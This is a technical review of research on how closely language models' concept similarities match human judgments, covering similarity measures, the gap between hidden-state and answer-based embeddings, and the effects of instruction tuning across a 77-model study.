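The appendix of the 77-model study gives the correlation of each benchmark with all three measures.

| Benchmark | Procrustes R² | CKA | RSA | Change from Procrustes R² to RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 | −0.10 |
| MMLU | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.62 | −0.09 |
| IFEval | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.01 |
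| MATH | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.51 | −0.10 |
| GPQA | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.46 | −0.10 |
| MuSR | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.33 | −0.03 |

CKA lowers every correlation slightly and leaves the order of the benchmarks unchanged. RSA moves IFEval from third to first, but its lead over BBH is only 0.03. Assuming 40 models had scores, Williams's test gives p ≈ 0.80, so chance could easily explain this lead. MuSR is last under all three measures.

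The choice of similarity measure affects the strength of the link between benchmark scores and alignment more than its direction. BBH accounts for 55% of the variation in alignment under Procrustes R², 49% under CKA and 41% under RSA. BBH and IFEval together account for about 70%, 63% and 60%, respectively.

The drop in BBH's correlation is harder to attribute to chance than the change in order. The models' Procrustes R² and RSA scores are so closely correlated (r = 0.97) that any benchmark should have similar correlations with both. With 40 models, a difference of 0.10 would therefore be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001). The correlations for MMLU, MATH and GPQA drop by about as much, while IFEval's hardly changes. Procrustes R² therefore seems to reflect something that RSA doesn't, which is associated more with knowledge and reasoning than with following instructions.

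One possible explanation is finer detail, such as colour in the four-object example. Models with more knowledge may arrange objects better within categories, which would raise Procrustes R² more than RSA. Noise in the answers is another possible explanation, but it fits less well. If noise were the cause, IFEval's correlation should drop too, because models that follow instructions well should give less noisy answers. The published correlations can't distinguish between these explanations. Separate alignment scores within and between categories, for all three measures, would be a better test.

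### Why the agreement is limited reassurance

Across the models, Procrustes R² correlates at 0.99 with CKA and 0.97 with RSA, and CKA correlates at 0.98 with RSA. Studdiford and colleagues take this as agreement and use only Procrustes R² in the rest of their analysis. Using one measure is reasonable for ranking models as different as GPT-J-6B and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

But all three measures use the same embedding of each model, built from its answers. If that embedding is poor only because the model answers badly, the model will score low on all three, even if its concepts are human-like. Detecting this requires a second kind of embedding, such as one taken from the model's hidden states.

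The correlations are also high partly because the models' scores vary so much. The top twelve models have much closer scores. If the measures differ as much on those twelve as on the other models, Procrustes R² would correlate at only about 0.7 with CKA and about 0.5 with RSA among the twelve. Someone choosing among the best models could easily get a different winner by using a different measure.

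In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) compared 27 representations of speech, including trained speech models, simple acoustic features and untrained networks. The rankings produced by RSA, CKA and Procrustes correlated at 0.94 to 0.97. When they left out the untrained networks and the other controls, the correlations across the remaining 16 representations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91. Much of the agreement had come from the fact that trained models are easy to tell apart from controls.

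*Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) reports a similar figure for brain data, with CKA and RSA correlating at 0.91 across brain regions. The versions of RSA that use ordinary and rank correlation agreed more closely, at 0.99. CKA gave higher alignment than RSA with a region involved in recognising objects and lower alignment with early visual areas, which the paper attributes to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant dimensions. The same sensitivity explains the result in the four-object example, where CKA gives the category axis almost all the weight.

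The measures can also all miss the same difference between models. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and pushed some of them to develop units that each specialise in one digit. Both kinds of network got about 98.5% of the digits right. RSA, CKA and Procrustes R² were nearly the same for both, at 0.94 or higher. Yet a measure of how the units divide up the work fell from 0.96 to 0.50, and the specialised networks did slightly worse on blurred images. All three similarity measures compare how the items are arranged, so they can't detect how a network produces that arrangement. Likewise, two models with identical maps of the 128 concepts could produce those maps in quite different ways.

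### Does the choice of items matter more?

Researchers have debated similarity measures for years, but Khaous and Wisniewski argue that the choice of items to compare deserves more attention. They tested this on vowels, which have a known layout that can be measured from the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract. Using recordings in 15 languages, they checked how well each representation reproduced the distances between vowels in that layout.

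They mainly compared pre-trained audio models with simple acoustic features. The pre-trained models scored higher under all three measures. As a share of the distance between untrained networks and a perfect score, the advantage was 9.4% under RSA, 8.7% under CKA and 6.7% under Procrustes. But the choice of vowels had a much larger effect. With five of the 28 English vowel categories chosen at random, the advantage differed by an average of 0.146 between choices, while the advantage itself was only 0.0545. The number of categories had no measurable effect.

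The ranking of the representations was more stable than the size of the advantage. Rankings from two random sets of five categories correlated at only 0.54, but the correlation rose to 0.93 with 14 categories and 0.97 with 20. For English, the RSA and Procrustes rankings correlated at 0.87. With the larger sets, switching measures therefore changed the ranking more than switching items did, even though the items had more effect on the scores.

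This matters for the 77-model study because a benchmark correlation depends on how the models' scores compare with one another, not on their absolute level. A different set of 128 objects would probably leave most of the model ranking intact. But this inference is only an analogy from vowels, which vary along two main dimensions, while everyday objects vary along dozens. Studdiford and colleagues' check with all 1,854 objects doesn't settle the question, because they still calculated alignment on the same 128.

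Coarse categories can also make weaker representations look better. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English categories into 12, the six weakest representations gained 0.12 on average and the six strongest only 0.03. The 128 objects include 31 foods, 20 animals, 15 items of clothing and ten vehicles or vehicle parts. A model may get a good part of its score from separating these groups, even if it doesn't capture which animals people find most alike. A set of 128 animals would be harder, and scores on it could correlate quite differently with BBH.

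Yamins and Nayebi (2026) conclude in *Contravariance Theory* that the choice between a loose and a strict similarity measure matters little for hard tasks. They prove that if two networks solve the same hard task with no superfluous units, and a linear formula converts one network's activity into the other's at two successive layers, then their individual units also match. Loose and strict measures therefore give the same result for these networks.

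These conditions don't fit the comparison of language models with people, because the models learned to predict text, the people judged photographs, and nobody has shown that either does its task with the fewest possible parts. Yamins and Nayebi also find that RSA can mislead even when two networks use the same features, because it is sensitive to how often and how strongly each feature occurs. In one of their examples, a researcher records only one of several equally strong groups of features in a layer. With four groups, the RSA score between the sample and the full layer is 1/√4, or 0.5, even though both come from the same network. The equal-weight model in the table loses points for a similar reason, since it has the right distinctions but not in the right proportions.

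### What would an unrelated map score?

CKA usually gives two unrelated maps a score above zero. With few items and many dimensions, two random maps can look similar by accident. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) showed this by comparing a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random tables of 1,024 rows and between ten and 250,000 columns. CKA rose steadily with the number of columns, although the tables were unrelated. In brain recordings from the THINGS project, shuffling the responses so that they no longer matched the right images made little difference to CKA.

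Murphy and colleagues give an approximate formula for this chance level. If both maps have *n* items and *p* dimensions, it simplifies to

$$\text{CKA by chance} \approx \frac{p}{p + n + 1}$$

For 128 concepts in 30 dimensions, the formula gives a chance level of 30/159, or about 0.19. It assumes that the points spread equally along all dimensions. Real maps have most of their spread in a few dimensions, so the true chance level is probably lower.

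The excess comes from the diagonal of each table, which holds each object's dot product with itself. These values are never negative, so the diagonals of any two tables agree to some extent. A corrected version of CKA leaves out the diagonals and averages zero for unrelated maps. The 77-model study doesn't mention using it.

Procrustes R² has the same problem, because the fit picks whichever rotation works best, so even an unrelated map scores above zero. If the maps were spread equally across all 30 dimensions, an unrelated map would reach an R² of about 0.17. GPT-J-6B scored only 0.025, so its chance level must have been far below 0.17, presumably because its map, the human map or both were concentrated in fewer dimensions. Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimator of CKA or the squared Procrustes distance from a sample can be unbiased. RSA is easier to interpret here because unrelated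 maps score about zero on average.

The bias matters less here than in brain research. Neuroscientists often compare network layers or brain regions with very different numbers of units, and the larger ones can appear more similar just because of their size. In the 77-model study, every map has the same 128 objects and 30 dimensions. The chance level should therefore be similar for most models, and adding the same amount to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. Bias could make the weakest models look somewhat more human-like than they are, but it is unlikely to have produced the link with benchmarks.

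*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that a widely used correction makes CKA too low when researchers record only a few of a brain's many neurons. This bias can't affect an answer-based embedding, which isn't a sample of neurons. Such an embedding has a different source of error, the limited number of answers, and none of these corrections addresses it.

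Xiong and colleagues advise using several measures together, as Studdiford and colleagues did. A shuffled control would also be useful. Randomly reassigning the 128 names on each model's map and recalculating all three scores would show how much of each score a model could get by chance.

### Similar answers with a different pattern

The measures so far all compare patterns among items. A simpler approach is to check whether a model gives the same answers as people, which can produce a different result. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) used 240 sentences of six kinds: conventional, idiomatic, emotional, funny, sarcastic and Gen Z slang. Half were altered versions, such as "eat the bullet" for "bite the bullet". Several language models rated every sentence from 1 to 10 on 40 questions,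 such as whether it was sarcastic. The 211 students answered the same questions for about 32 sentences each.

The researchers calculated two scores from these ratings. For surface agreement, they averaged each of the 40 ratings over all sentences of one kind and correlated the model's averages with people's. For RSA, they treated each sentence's 40 ratings as a point, measured the distance between every two sentences, and correlated the model's distances with people's. With the more detailed of two prompts, GPT-4 scored 0.76 on surface agreement and 0.64 on RSA. Gemma-2-9B scored 0.71 and 0.65, Mistral-7B 0.69 and 0.49, and Llama-3.2-3B 0.30 and 0.19.

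Bollepally and colleagues conclude that similar answers may come from different underlying representations, but the gap between surface agreement and RSA scores is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Surface agreement uses averages over at least twenty sentences, which cancels much of the random error in single ratings. RSA uses each sentence separately and keeps that error, so even a model with exactly the same concepts as people would probably score lower on RSA. Comparing two groups of people would show how much lower, but the figures are inconsistent. The paper reports RSA between human groups of 0.95 to 1.00 in the first study and 0.75 to 0.85 in the second, although only the models' prompt changed. If the lower range is right, GPT-4's 0.64 isn't far below the agreement between groups of people.

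Both scores also come from the models' answers, so neither measures what happens inside the model. The same is true of the 77-model study, where "representation" also means a pattern in the answers.

The models rank in mostly the same order on both scores. With the detailed prompt, GPT-4 and Gemma-2-9B were at the top on both, Mistral-7B was third and Llama-3.2-3B was last. With the simpler prompt, Llama was far behind Mistral on surface agreement (0.31 against 0.68) but level with it on RSA (both 0.49). Llama's RSA score fell from 0.49 to 0.19 when the researchers asked it for a one-sentence justification and a number strictly between 1 and 10. That change is larger than any that Studdiford and colleagues found by switching measures.

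## Does the link hold for embeddings read from inside the model?

Researchers have compared models' internal representations with people's judgments, but no published study seems to have correlated the results with benchmark scores across many models. The indirect evidence is mixed. Representations read from small models given a single word match people's judgments about as well as those from larger models that do far better on benchmarks. In one study where models had to work out a concept from its definition, their internal structure tracked their benchmark scores, but the study measured closeness to another model rather than to people.

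### Why written answers can mislead

If a model can't follow the prompt, an embedding built from its answers will be poor, however human-like its internal representations are. Suppose those representations match people's choices in 80% of triplets. If the model answers according to them half the time and otherwise picks one of the two items at random, it will agree with people in only 65% of triplets.

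Reading activations would avoid this problem, but Studdiford and colleagues decided against it partly because there is no general rule for which activations to read. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a new list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with 3,584 numbers per token, while Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers. A researcher has to choose a layer, a token and the text around the word, and a choice that suits one model may not suit another.

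Studdiford and colleagues also wanted a "species-fair" comparison, in which people and models take the same test. They argue that this ensures any difference in alignment is a real difference in representation. They take the term from the psychologist Chaz Firestone, whose paper is about the gap between what a system can do and what it shows on a test. That gap is also the main objection to their method, because the same test is fair only if both people and models can take it.

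Linhardt and colleagues found that asking models the same question as human raters, in the same words, can be quite unfair to the models. Most scored close to zero because their replies didn't fit the expected format. They needed extra instructions to answer with exactly one word, not to repeat the reference word and not to write a full sentence. Even then, swapping the order of the two options made a large difference for the smaller Qwen models.

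Poor instruction following probably doesn't explain the whole benchmark link, though. A partial correlation combines the figures for BBH and alignment (0.74), IFEval and alignment (0.68), and BBH and IFEval (0.44) to estimate how closely BBH and alignment would go together among models with equal IFEval scores:

$$\frac{0.74 - 0.68 \times 0.44}{\sqrt{(1-0.68^2)(1-0.44^2)}} \approx 0.67$$

Most of the link remains after controlling for IFEval scores. But this control is imperfect, because IFEval tests skills such as writing more than 400 words on request, which differ from the skill of choosing between an owl and a taxi.

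The answers that Studdiford and colleagues held back could be a better check. If a model's map predicts its own held-back answers well but doesn't resemble the human map, the model answers consistently but differently from people. If the map predicts them only about half the time, the answers are mostly noise, and a low alignment score is weak evidence about the model's concepts. Studdiford and colleagues show this accuracy for three sizes of Gemma 3 but not for every model, and they don't report how many of each model's answers were unusable.

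### Small models with human-like hidden states

Linhardt and colleagues measured both the hidden states and the answers of 32 models from six families, 17 of them base models and 15 instruction-tuned. The largest had nine billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. The human judgments of the word triplets came from 1,322 raters. Excluding ties left 2,539 triplets with a majority choice.

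The researchers gave the model each word separately and recorded its hidden state, a list of numbers, at the word's last token. They then compared these lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For the reference word "truck", the model's choice was whichever of "tanker" and "upholstery" had the higher similarity to it. Choice accuracy is the share of triplets in which the model's choice was also the word most people chose. Guessing gives 0.50, and the average human rater agreed with the majority at a rate of 0.82.

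The researchers also gave the instruction-tuned models the same questions as text prompts, with the options in random order, and averaged the results over three runs. The table gives choice accuracy for the base and tuned versions of ten of the models.

| Model | Hidden states, base | Hidden states, tuned | Written answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
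| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| OpenELM-450M | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.00 |

Written answers improve steadily with model size, but scores from the hidden states hardly change. The smallest tuned Qwen model's written answers are no better than chance, yet its hidden states score 0.80, slightly higher than those of the version with 14 times as many parameters. Only 4% of the smaller model's answers were unusable, so formatting isn't the main problem. The model seems to hold information about similarity that it can't use when it answers.

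Among the 11 tuned models that gave usable answers, hidden-state accuracy and written accuracy correlate at only about 0.17. Hidden-state accuracy varies by five percentage points across these models, so even a real relationship would be hard to detect. Written accuracy varies by 39 points, so a ranking based on written answers would mostly reflect how well the models answer rather than differences in their hidden states.

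The Qwen base models offer a rough test of whether higher benchmark scores go with more human-like embeddings. Their scores rise considerably from the smallest model to the largest, but their hidden-state accuracy stays at 0.66 or 0.67. The most accurate base model, OpenELM-450M, matches the human average, although models with about 450 million parameters usually do little better than guessing on tests like MMLU.

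### How far to trust the hidden-state scores

Linhardt and colleagues report each model's best layer, which inflates the accuracy of the hidden states. They recorded three sets of hidden states per layer, so the score for Qwen-2.5-7B is the highest of 84. With 2,539 triplets, each score has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, so picking the highest could add a point or two. A fairer method would choose the layer on half of the triplets and measure accuracy on the other half. However, this bias can't explain why small models did so well, because larger models generally have more layers to choose from.

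A high score at the best layer also shows only that the model contains human-like similarities, and later layers may not use them to produce the answer. In OpenELM-1.1B, accuracy rises almost continuously over the first two thirds of the network, while in Gemma-2-2B it has two separate peaks. These differences support Studdiford and colleagues' concern that there is no standard place in a model to read embeddings from.

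Many of the triplets are also easy. People and all the base models agreed that "stroller" is closer to "pushchair" than to "harbor", and that "telescope" is closer to "binoculars" than to "university". A small model can get these right without representing the concepts in detail. Procrustes R² on 128 objects is more demanding because it also depends on how a model arranges objects within a category, such as animals or foods. Larger models might have more human-like internal embeddings in ways that triplets like these are too coarse to show.

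A model that reaches 0.82 may still err on different triplets from a typical person. People mostly depart from the majority when the choice is close. To see whether models do too, Linhardt and colleagues compared how much people agreed on each triplet with how clearly the hidden states favoured one word. The correlation was below 0.4 for every model. Some of the models' errors were on triplets where people largely agreed. For "dryer", most people chose "lint" over "dishwasher", while the base models chose "dishwasher". Linhardt and colleagues suggest that people sometimes match words by association where models match them by type, though they base this on a handful of examples.

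Linhardt and colleagues also raise the possibility that hidden-state alignment roughly limits how aligned a model's answers can be, but their results for two reasoning models count against this. These were small Qwen models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering. The larger one scored 0.71 on its hidden states but 0.80 on its answers. They speculate that a model that can reason at length has less need for similarities that are easy to read from a single word. Both models started from versions of Qwen specialised in mathematics, which could also have lowered their hidden-state scores. If the speculation is right, hidden states for single words could understate how human-like the concepts of today's reasoning models are.

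### The same models in both studies

Both studies include the base and tuned versions of the same three models. The studies use different scales, so a gain of 0.1 in Procrustes R² is not equivalent to a gain of 0.1 in choice accuracy. It is more useful to compare the patterns in the scores than the sizes of the gains.

| Model | Procrustes R² from answers, base → tuned | Hidden-state accuracy, base → tuned |
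|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.126 → 0.321 | 0.77 → 0.79 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.178 → 0.440 | 0.77 → 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.104 → 0.459 | 0.66 → 0.79 |

Both measures rise with tuning in all three cases, but the Gemma models' hidden states were already close to the human average before tuning. Base Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini, a tuned Microsoft model, both have a hidden-state accuracy of 0.77. On the answer-based measure, base Gemma-2-9B scores 0.178 and Phi-3.5-mini scores 0.457. The base Gemma model's low answer-based score is therefore probably due more to how it answers than to its concepts.

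Qwen2.5-7B is different because its base version also has one of the lowest hidden-state scores. Tuning may have reorganised its concepts as well as teaching it to answer. But Linhardt and colleagues gave base models only the word, while tuned models received it inside a chat template, and the surrounding text alone can change the hidden states. Giving the base model the same template would show how much of the gain comes from tuning.

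Nine models with a hidden-state score are also in the 77-model ranking. Across these nine, Procrustes R² and hidden-state accuracy correlate at about 0.63, or 0.52 without the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The two measures probably have something in common, but nine models are too few to be sure. The measures are also based on different words and human judgments, which would weaken the correlation even if the models' answers reflected their hidden states perfectly.

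### Do a model's answers reflect its own hidden states?

Comparing a model's answers with its own hidden states avoids this mismatch. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 common English nouns and more than 17.5 million trials. The study uses no human judgments, so it tests whether a model's answers are a good substitute for its hidden states, not whether either is human-like.

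The models did two tasks. In forced choice, a model was given one noun and 16 candidates and had to pick the two most closely related to it. Over 313 trials per noun, every other noun in the list appeared once as a candidate. In free association, the model was given only the noun and produced five words, and the researchers repeated this 126 times. They treated two nouns as similar if the model had given many of the same words for both. For instance, if a model often picks "claw" and "forest" for both lion and owl, those two nouns count as similar.

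To get hidden states for each noun, Schiekiera and colleagues placed it in four kinds of text: 50 ordinary sentences, a question about the word's meaning, and the instructions for each of the two tasks. They computed similarities between the nouns at every layer and used RSA to compare them with the similarities from the answers. Averaged over all layers, texts and models, the correlation was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association.

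A correlation of 0.43 means that the answers account for only about 18% of the variation in hidden-state similarity. But 0.43 is an average over all layers, so it isn't comparable with Linhardt and colleagues' best-layer scores. The correlation varies with the model and the text, from 0.08 for Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary sentences to 0.55 for Gemma-2-9B with the forced-choice instructions. The text also affects where the match is closest. With the question about meaning or the task instructions, it was closest about 30% of the way through the network, compared with about 72% for ordinary sentences.

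The hidden states of the other seven models predicted a model's hidden-state similarities much better than its own answers did. The other models' average similarities correlated at 0.74 with the model's. Part of this advantage comes from the method, since all the hidden states came from the same texts and none of the answers did. Still, when Schiekiera and colleagues predicted a model's hidden-state similarities from those of the other models and from two older sets of word representations, adding the model's forced choices raised the R² by only about 0.02.

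This suggests that models can differ more in their answers than in their hidden states. Each model's answers also differ from the others' in a consistent way. A simple classifier identified which of the eight models had produced a noun's forced-choice similarities 99.96% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Some of these differences may come from the models' concepts, and some from tendencies that only affect how they pick words from a list.

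The better result for forced choice is reassuring for the 77-model study, because triplets also make a model choose between given options. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the advantage to the limited set of options, which leads different nouns to share many responses. Free associations draw on a much larger vocabulary and overlap less. But they didn't test triplets or base models. They also asked a model again when its reply broke the rules. Before these retries, 85% of forced-choice replies were valid, but only 62% of the worst model's were. The match between answers and hidden states is probably weaker for many models in the 77-model study, which includes base models and much smaller ones.

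### A structure that capable models share

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to linking hidden states with both benchmarks and people. It covers 67 base models. The researchers gave each model a definition of an object and let it work out the name, as in a reverse dictionary. Using definitions avoids ambiguous names such as "bat". The prompt began with a few examples, each with a definition, an arrow and the right word, and ended with a new definition and an arrow. The researchers read the hidden state at that last arrow, in the second-to-last layer, just before the model produced a word.

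The main model, Meta's LLaMA3-70B, named 89% of the THINGS objects correctly when given 24 examples. The similarities between its embeddings of the objects also settled into a stable pattern that hardly depended on which examples it had seen. Xu and colleagues used RSA to measure how closely every other model matched this pattern. Models that named more than 70% of the objects correctly had similar patterns, while those that named fewer than 50% differed from the rest and from one another.

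Closeness to LLaMA3-70B also predicted performance on seven multiple-choice benchmarks of language understanding and reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.83. None of the seven was among the six benchmarks in the 77-model study. Xu and colleagues counted the option to which a model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so the models didn't have to write one. Poor instruction following therefore can't explain the correlation, which makes it the best evidence that benchmark scores are related to something in the hidden states.

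LLaMA3-70B's embeddings also resemble human judgments. On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity, the similarities between its embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the ratings. The static word embeddings from fastText, which did well in the 77-model study, reached 0.46. On the THINGS triplets, LLaMA3-70B predicted 52.4% of individual people's choices and fastText predicted 43.5%. Guessing would get 33% and the ceiling is about 68%, so LLaMA3-70B covers a little over half of that range.

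It is tempting to join the two findings and conclude that models with higher benchmark scores have more human-like hidden states. But Xu and colleagues' comparisons with people are for LLaMA3-70B, and a model can move closer to LLaMA3-70B without moving closer to people. Let *c* be the correlation between a model's similarities and LLaMA3-70B's, and *h* the correlation between LLaMA3-70B's and people's. The correlation between the model's similarities and people's can then be anywhere in the range

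$$ch \pm \sqrt{(1-c^2)(1-h^2)}$$

If *h* is 0.78, a model with a *c* of 0.9 could correlate with people at anything from 0.43 to 0.97, and a model with a *c* of 0.7 at anything from 0.10 to 0.99. The second model could therefore correlate much more strongly with people than the first, even though it correlates less with LLaMA3-70B.

If models differed from LLaMA3-70B in ways unrelated to human judgments, we would expect the first model to correlate with people at *ch*, or 0.70, and the second at 0.55, so the conclusion would hold on average. But models may also resemble LLaMA3-70B because they make the same errors. LLaMA3-70B failed most often on triplets that people had decided by colour, followed by texture and shape, all of which are hard to learn from text. Other models trained only on text probably have the same weakness. A model that represented colour better would be less like LLaMA3-70B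 and more like people, so judging it by its similarity to LLaMA3-70B would underrate it.

The reverse-dictionary method also makes the hidden states depend on the model's ability to solve a task, which is to identify a concept from its description. A weak model may fail to identify the moon from "Earth's natural satellite", in which case the hidden state at the arrow doesn't represent the moon. The same model might place the moon sensibly among other concepts if given the word itself. This could explain why Xu and colleagues found a strong relationship with performance, while Linhardt and colleagues, who gave the models single words, found almost no relationship with model size.

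### What a direct test would require

How researchers read the hidden states can even change whether a language model beats a simple word representation. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) also compared models with people's odd-one-out choices. fastText and word2vec, another static method, both had rank correlations above 0.5 with the human similarities. The correlations were lower for BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, although these models can do far more than static word representations. Xu and colleagues found the opposite order for LLaMA3-70B, a much larger and newer model that they gave definitions and examples. A direct test would therefore have to use the same reading method for every model, and preferably repeat the comparison with other methods.

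The nearest existing result comes from brain recordings. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.77 between language models' IFEval scores and how closely their representations match human brain activity. The confidence interval, 0.59 to 0.88, implies a sample of about 35 models. Brain activity is a different target from people's judgments of concepts such as lions and taxis, but a model doesn't need to follow instructions for its representations to match brain recordings. In the 77-model study, IFEval's correlation of 0.68 with alignment measured from models' answers may therefore reflect more than the ability to answer the question.

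Most of the material for a direct test already exists. The models in the 77-model study are open, so researchers could run the 128 object names through each one, putting the names in the same short sentence for base and tuned versions. They could choose the best layer using half the objects and calculate Procrustes R² on the other half, then correlate the results with the BBH scores that Studdiford and colleagues have. A correlation near 0.74 would show that the link doesn't depend on written answers. A much lower one would suggest that BBH mainly predicts how well a model can express its concepts, provided the hidden-state scores varied enough between models for a correlation to show up.

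## Which types of model match human concepts best?

Instruction-tuned models match human concepts best. In the 77-model study, the 18 best-aligned models are all instruction-tuned, and the best base model, Falcon3-10B-Base, ranks 19th with a Procrustes R² of 0.406. Instruction tuning is also the strongest predictor of alignment in a regression that includes the models' other design features. The evidence on architecture and image training is much weaker, because the study included only a few models of each less common type.

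### All the design features at once

Newer models tend to have wider layers, accept longer texts and come in tuned versions, so a simple comparison can't show which of these features matters. Studdiford and colleagues used a mixed-effects regression, which estimates the effect of each feature with the others held fixed and gives each model family its own baseline. If all Qwen models scored a little higher because of their training text, the Qwen baseline would account for the difference, and the regression wouldn't attribute it to their layer widths.

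The regression predicts a model's alignment by adding up contributions:

$$\text{alignment} \approx \text{family baseline} + 0.13\,T + 0.049\,M + 0.048\,E + 0.042\,C - 0.045\,H - 0.102\,V + \dots$$

*T* is 1 for a tuned model and 0 for a base model, and *V* is 1 for a model that also learned from images. The dots stand for features with no reliable effect, such as vocabulary size.

| Feature | Coefficient | Standard error | Coefficient divided by error |
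|---|---|---|---|
| *T*: instruction tuning | 0.13 | 0.024 | 5.4 |
| *C*: context length, the longest text a model can take in | 0.042 | 0.015 | 2.8 |
| *M*: width of the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately | 0.049 | 0.018 | 2.7 |
| *E*: length of each hidden state | 0.048 | 0.022 | 2.2 |
| *H*: number of attention heads, the parts that draw in information from other tokens | −0.045 | not given | – |
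| *V*: training on images | −0.102 | 0.052 | −2.0 |

The coefficient for tuning is the predicted difference between a tuned and a base model that are otherwise alike. Studdiford and colleagues don't give the units of the other quantities, but they are almost certainly standard deviations, because in raw units the MLP width coefficient of 0.049 would add about 200 to the alignment of a model with a width of 4,096. If so, a model one standard deviation above the average in MLP width should score about 0.10 higher than a model one standard deviation below it. That difference is nearly as large as the effect of tuning, though the estimate for tuning is much more certain.

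The estimates for width may also be off because some of the specifications listed in the study are wrong. It gives the width of the hidden states as 4,096 instead of 3,584 for Qwen2.5-7B, and as 6,144 instead of 4,608 for Gemma-2-27B. If the regression used these figures, it may have attributed the effect of one feature to another that tends to increase with it. Such estimates can shift easily. For example, models with more attention heads tend to align better with human concepts (r = 0.52), but slightly worse when the other features are held fixed. One reason could be that adding heads without widening the hidden states usually makes each head narrower.

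The effect of context length may not come from the length itself, because a question about a lion, an owl and a taxi needs only a few dozen tokens. Studdiford and colleagues suggest that training models to reason over long texts also improves them on short tasks. Context length could also reflect a model's age, since newer models usually accept longer texts and have had better training in other ways. In one close comparison from the ranking, between two tuned versions of Phi-3-medium, the version with a context of about 4,000 tokens is slightly better aligned than the version with about 128,000 (0.469 against 0.450).

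Together, the features account for 78% of the variation in alignment. This is a good fit, but the formula includes about a dozen features and a baseline for each family, which is a lot of parameters to fit to 77 models.

### The same models before and after tuning

The regression uses a separate baseline for each family but the same gain from tuning for all of them. The ranking includes both base and tuned versions of 18 models, and their gains from tuning vary widely. The table lists eleven of these pairs.

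| Model | Base | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.143 | 0.460 | +0.317 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.127 | 0.431 | +0.304 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.147 | 0.438 | +0.291 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.294 | 0.446 | +0.152 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.363 | 0.492 | +0.129 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.369 | 0.433 | +0.064 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.357 | 0.418 | +0.061 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.122 | 0.160 | +0.038 |
| AMD-OLMo-1B | 0.113 | 0.108 | −0.005 |
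| Gemma-3-270M | 0.092 | 0.085 | −0.007 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.175 | 0.103 | −0.072 |

Across all 18 pairs, the average gain from tuning is 0.136, almost the same as the regression's estimate. But the gains have a standard deviation of 0.126, and three are negative. Two of those three are too small to mean much and come from very small models that score about 0.1 with or without tuning. Falcon-7B is the only model that clearly scores lower after tuning.

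Much of the variation comes from the base models. The nine Gemma and Qwen pairs with at least four billion parameters have base scores from 0.104 to 0.369, but their tuned scores all lie between 0.418 and 0.492. Models with lower base scores gain more from tuning. This may be because the base models have fairly similar concepts but differ in how well they handle the question. For example, base Gemma-2-27B scores more than twice as high as base Gemma-3-27B, but it seems unlikely that the newer model has much worse concepts of everyday things such as owls and taxis.

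The prompts also differed between the two versions of a model. Each version ran with its default settings for how randomly it picks words, and these can differ too. More randomness makes the answers noisier and the map worse. A cleaner comparison would give both versions the same prompt and record the probability each assigns to "owl" and to "taxi", without having them write an answer.

Tuning seems to draw members of a category together on the map and push different categories apart. Studdiford and colleagues saw this in two-dimensional pictures made with t-SNE, a method that can exaggerate clusters, so it is only a visual impression. Noisy answers would also blur the categories, so the pictures can't show whether tuning changed the concepts or only how reliably the model reports them. Linhardt and colleagues found that tuning usually brings hidden states closer to human judgments, which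 suggests that it does some of both.

### Which stage of tuning matters?

Developers usually tune a model in stages. Supervised tuning trains it to imitate example answers. Preference tuning, done here with direct preference optimization (DPO), trains it to make the preferred answer in a pair more likely than the other. Some developers then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

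Few developers publish a model at every stage of training. Studdiford and colleagues found suitable versions of Llama-3.1-8B, AMD's Instella-3B, and two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). However, the Llama row in their table is wrong. Its "base" score of 0.358 is identical to the ranking's score for Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B, and its "RLVR" score of 0.424 is identical to that for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

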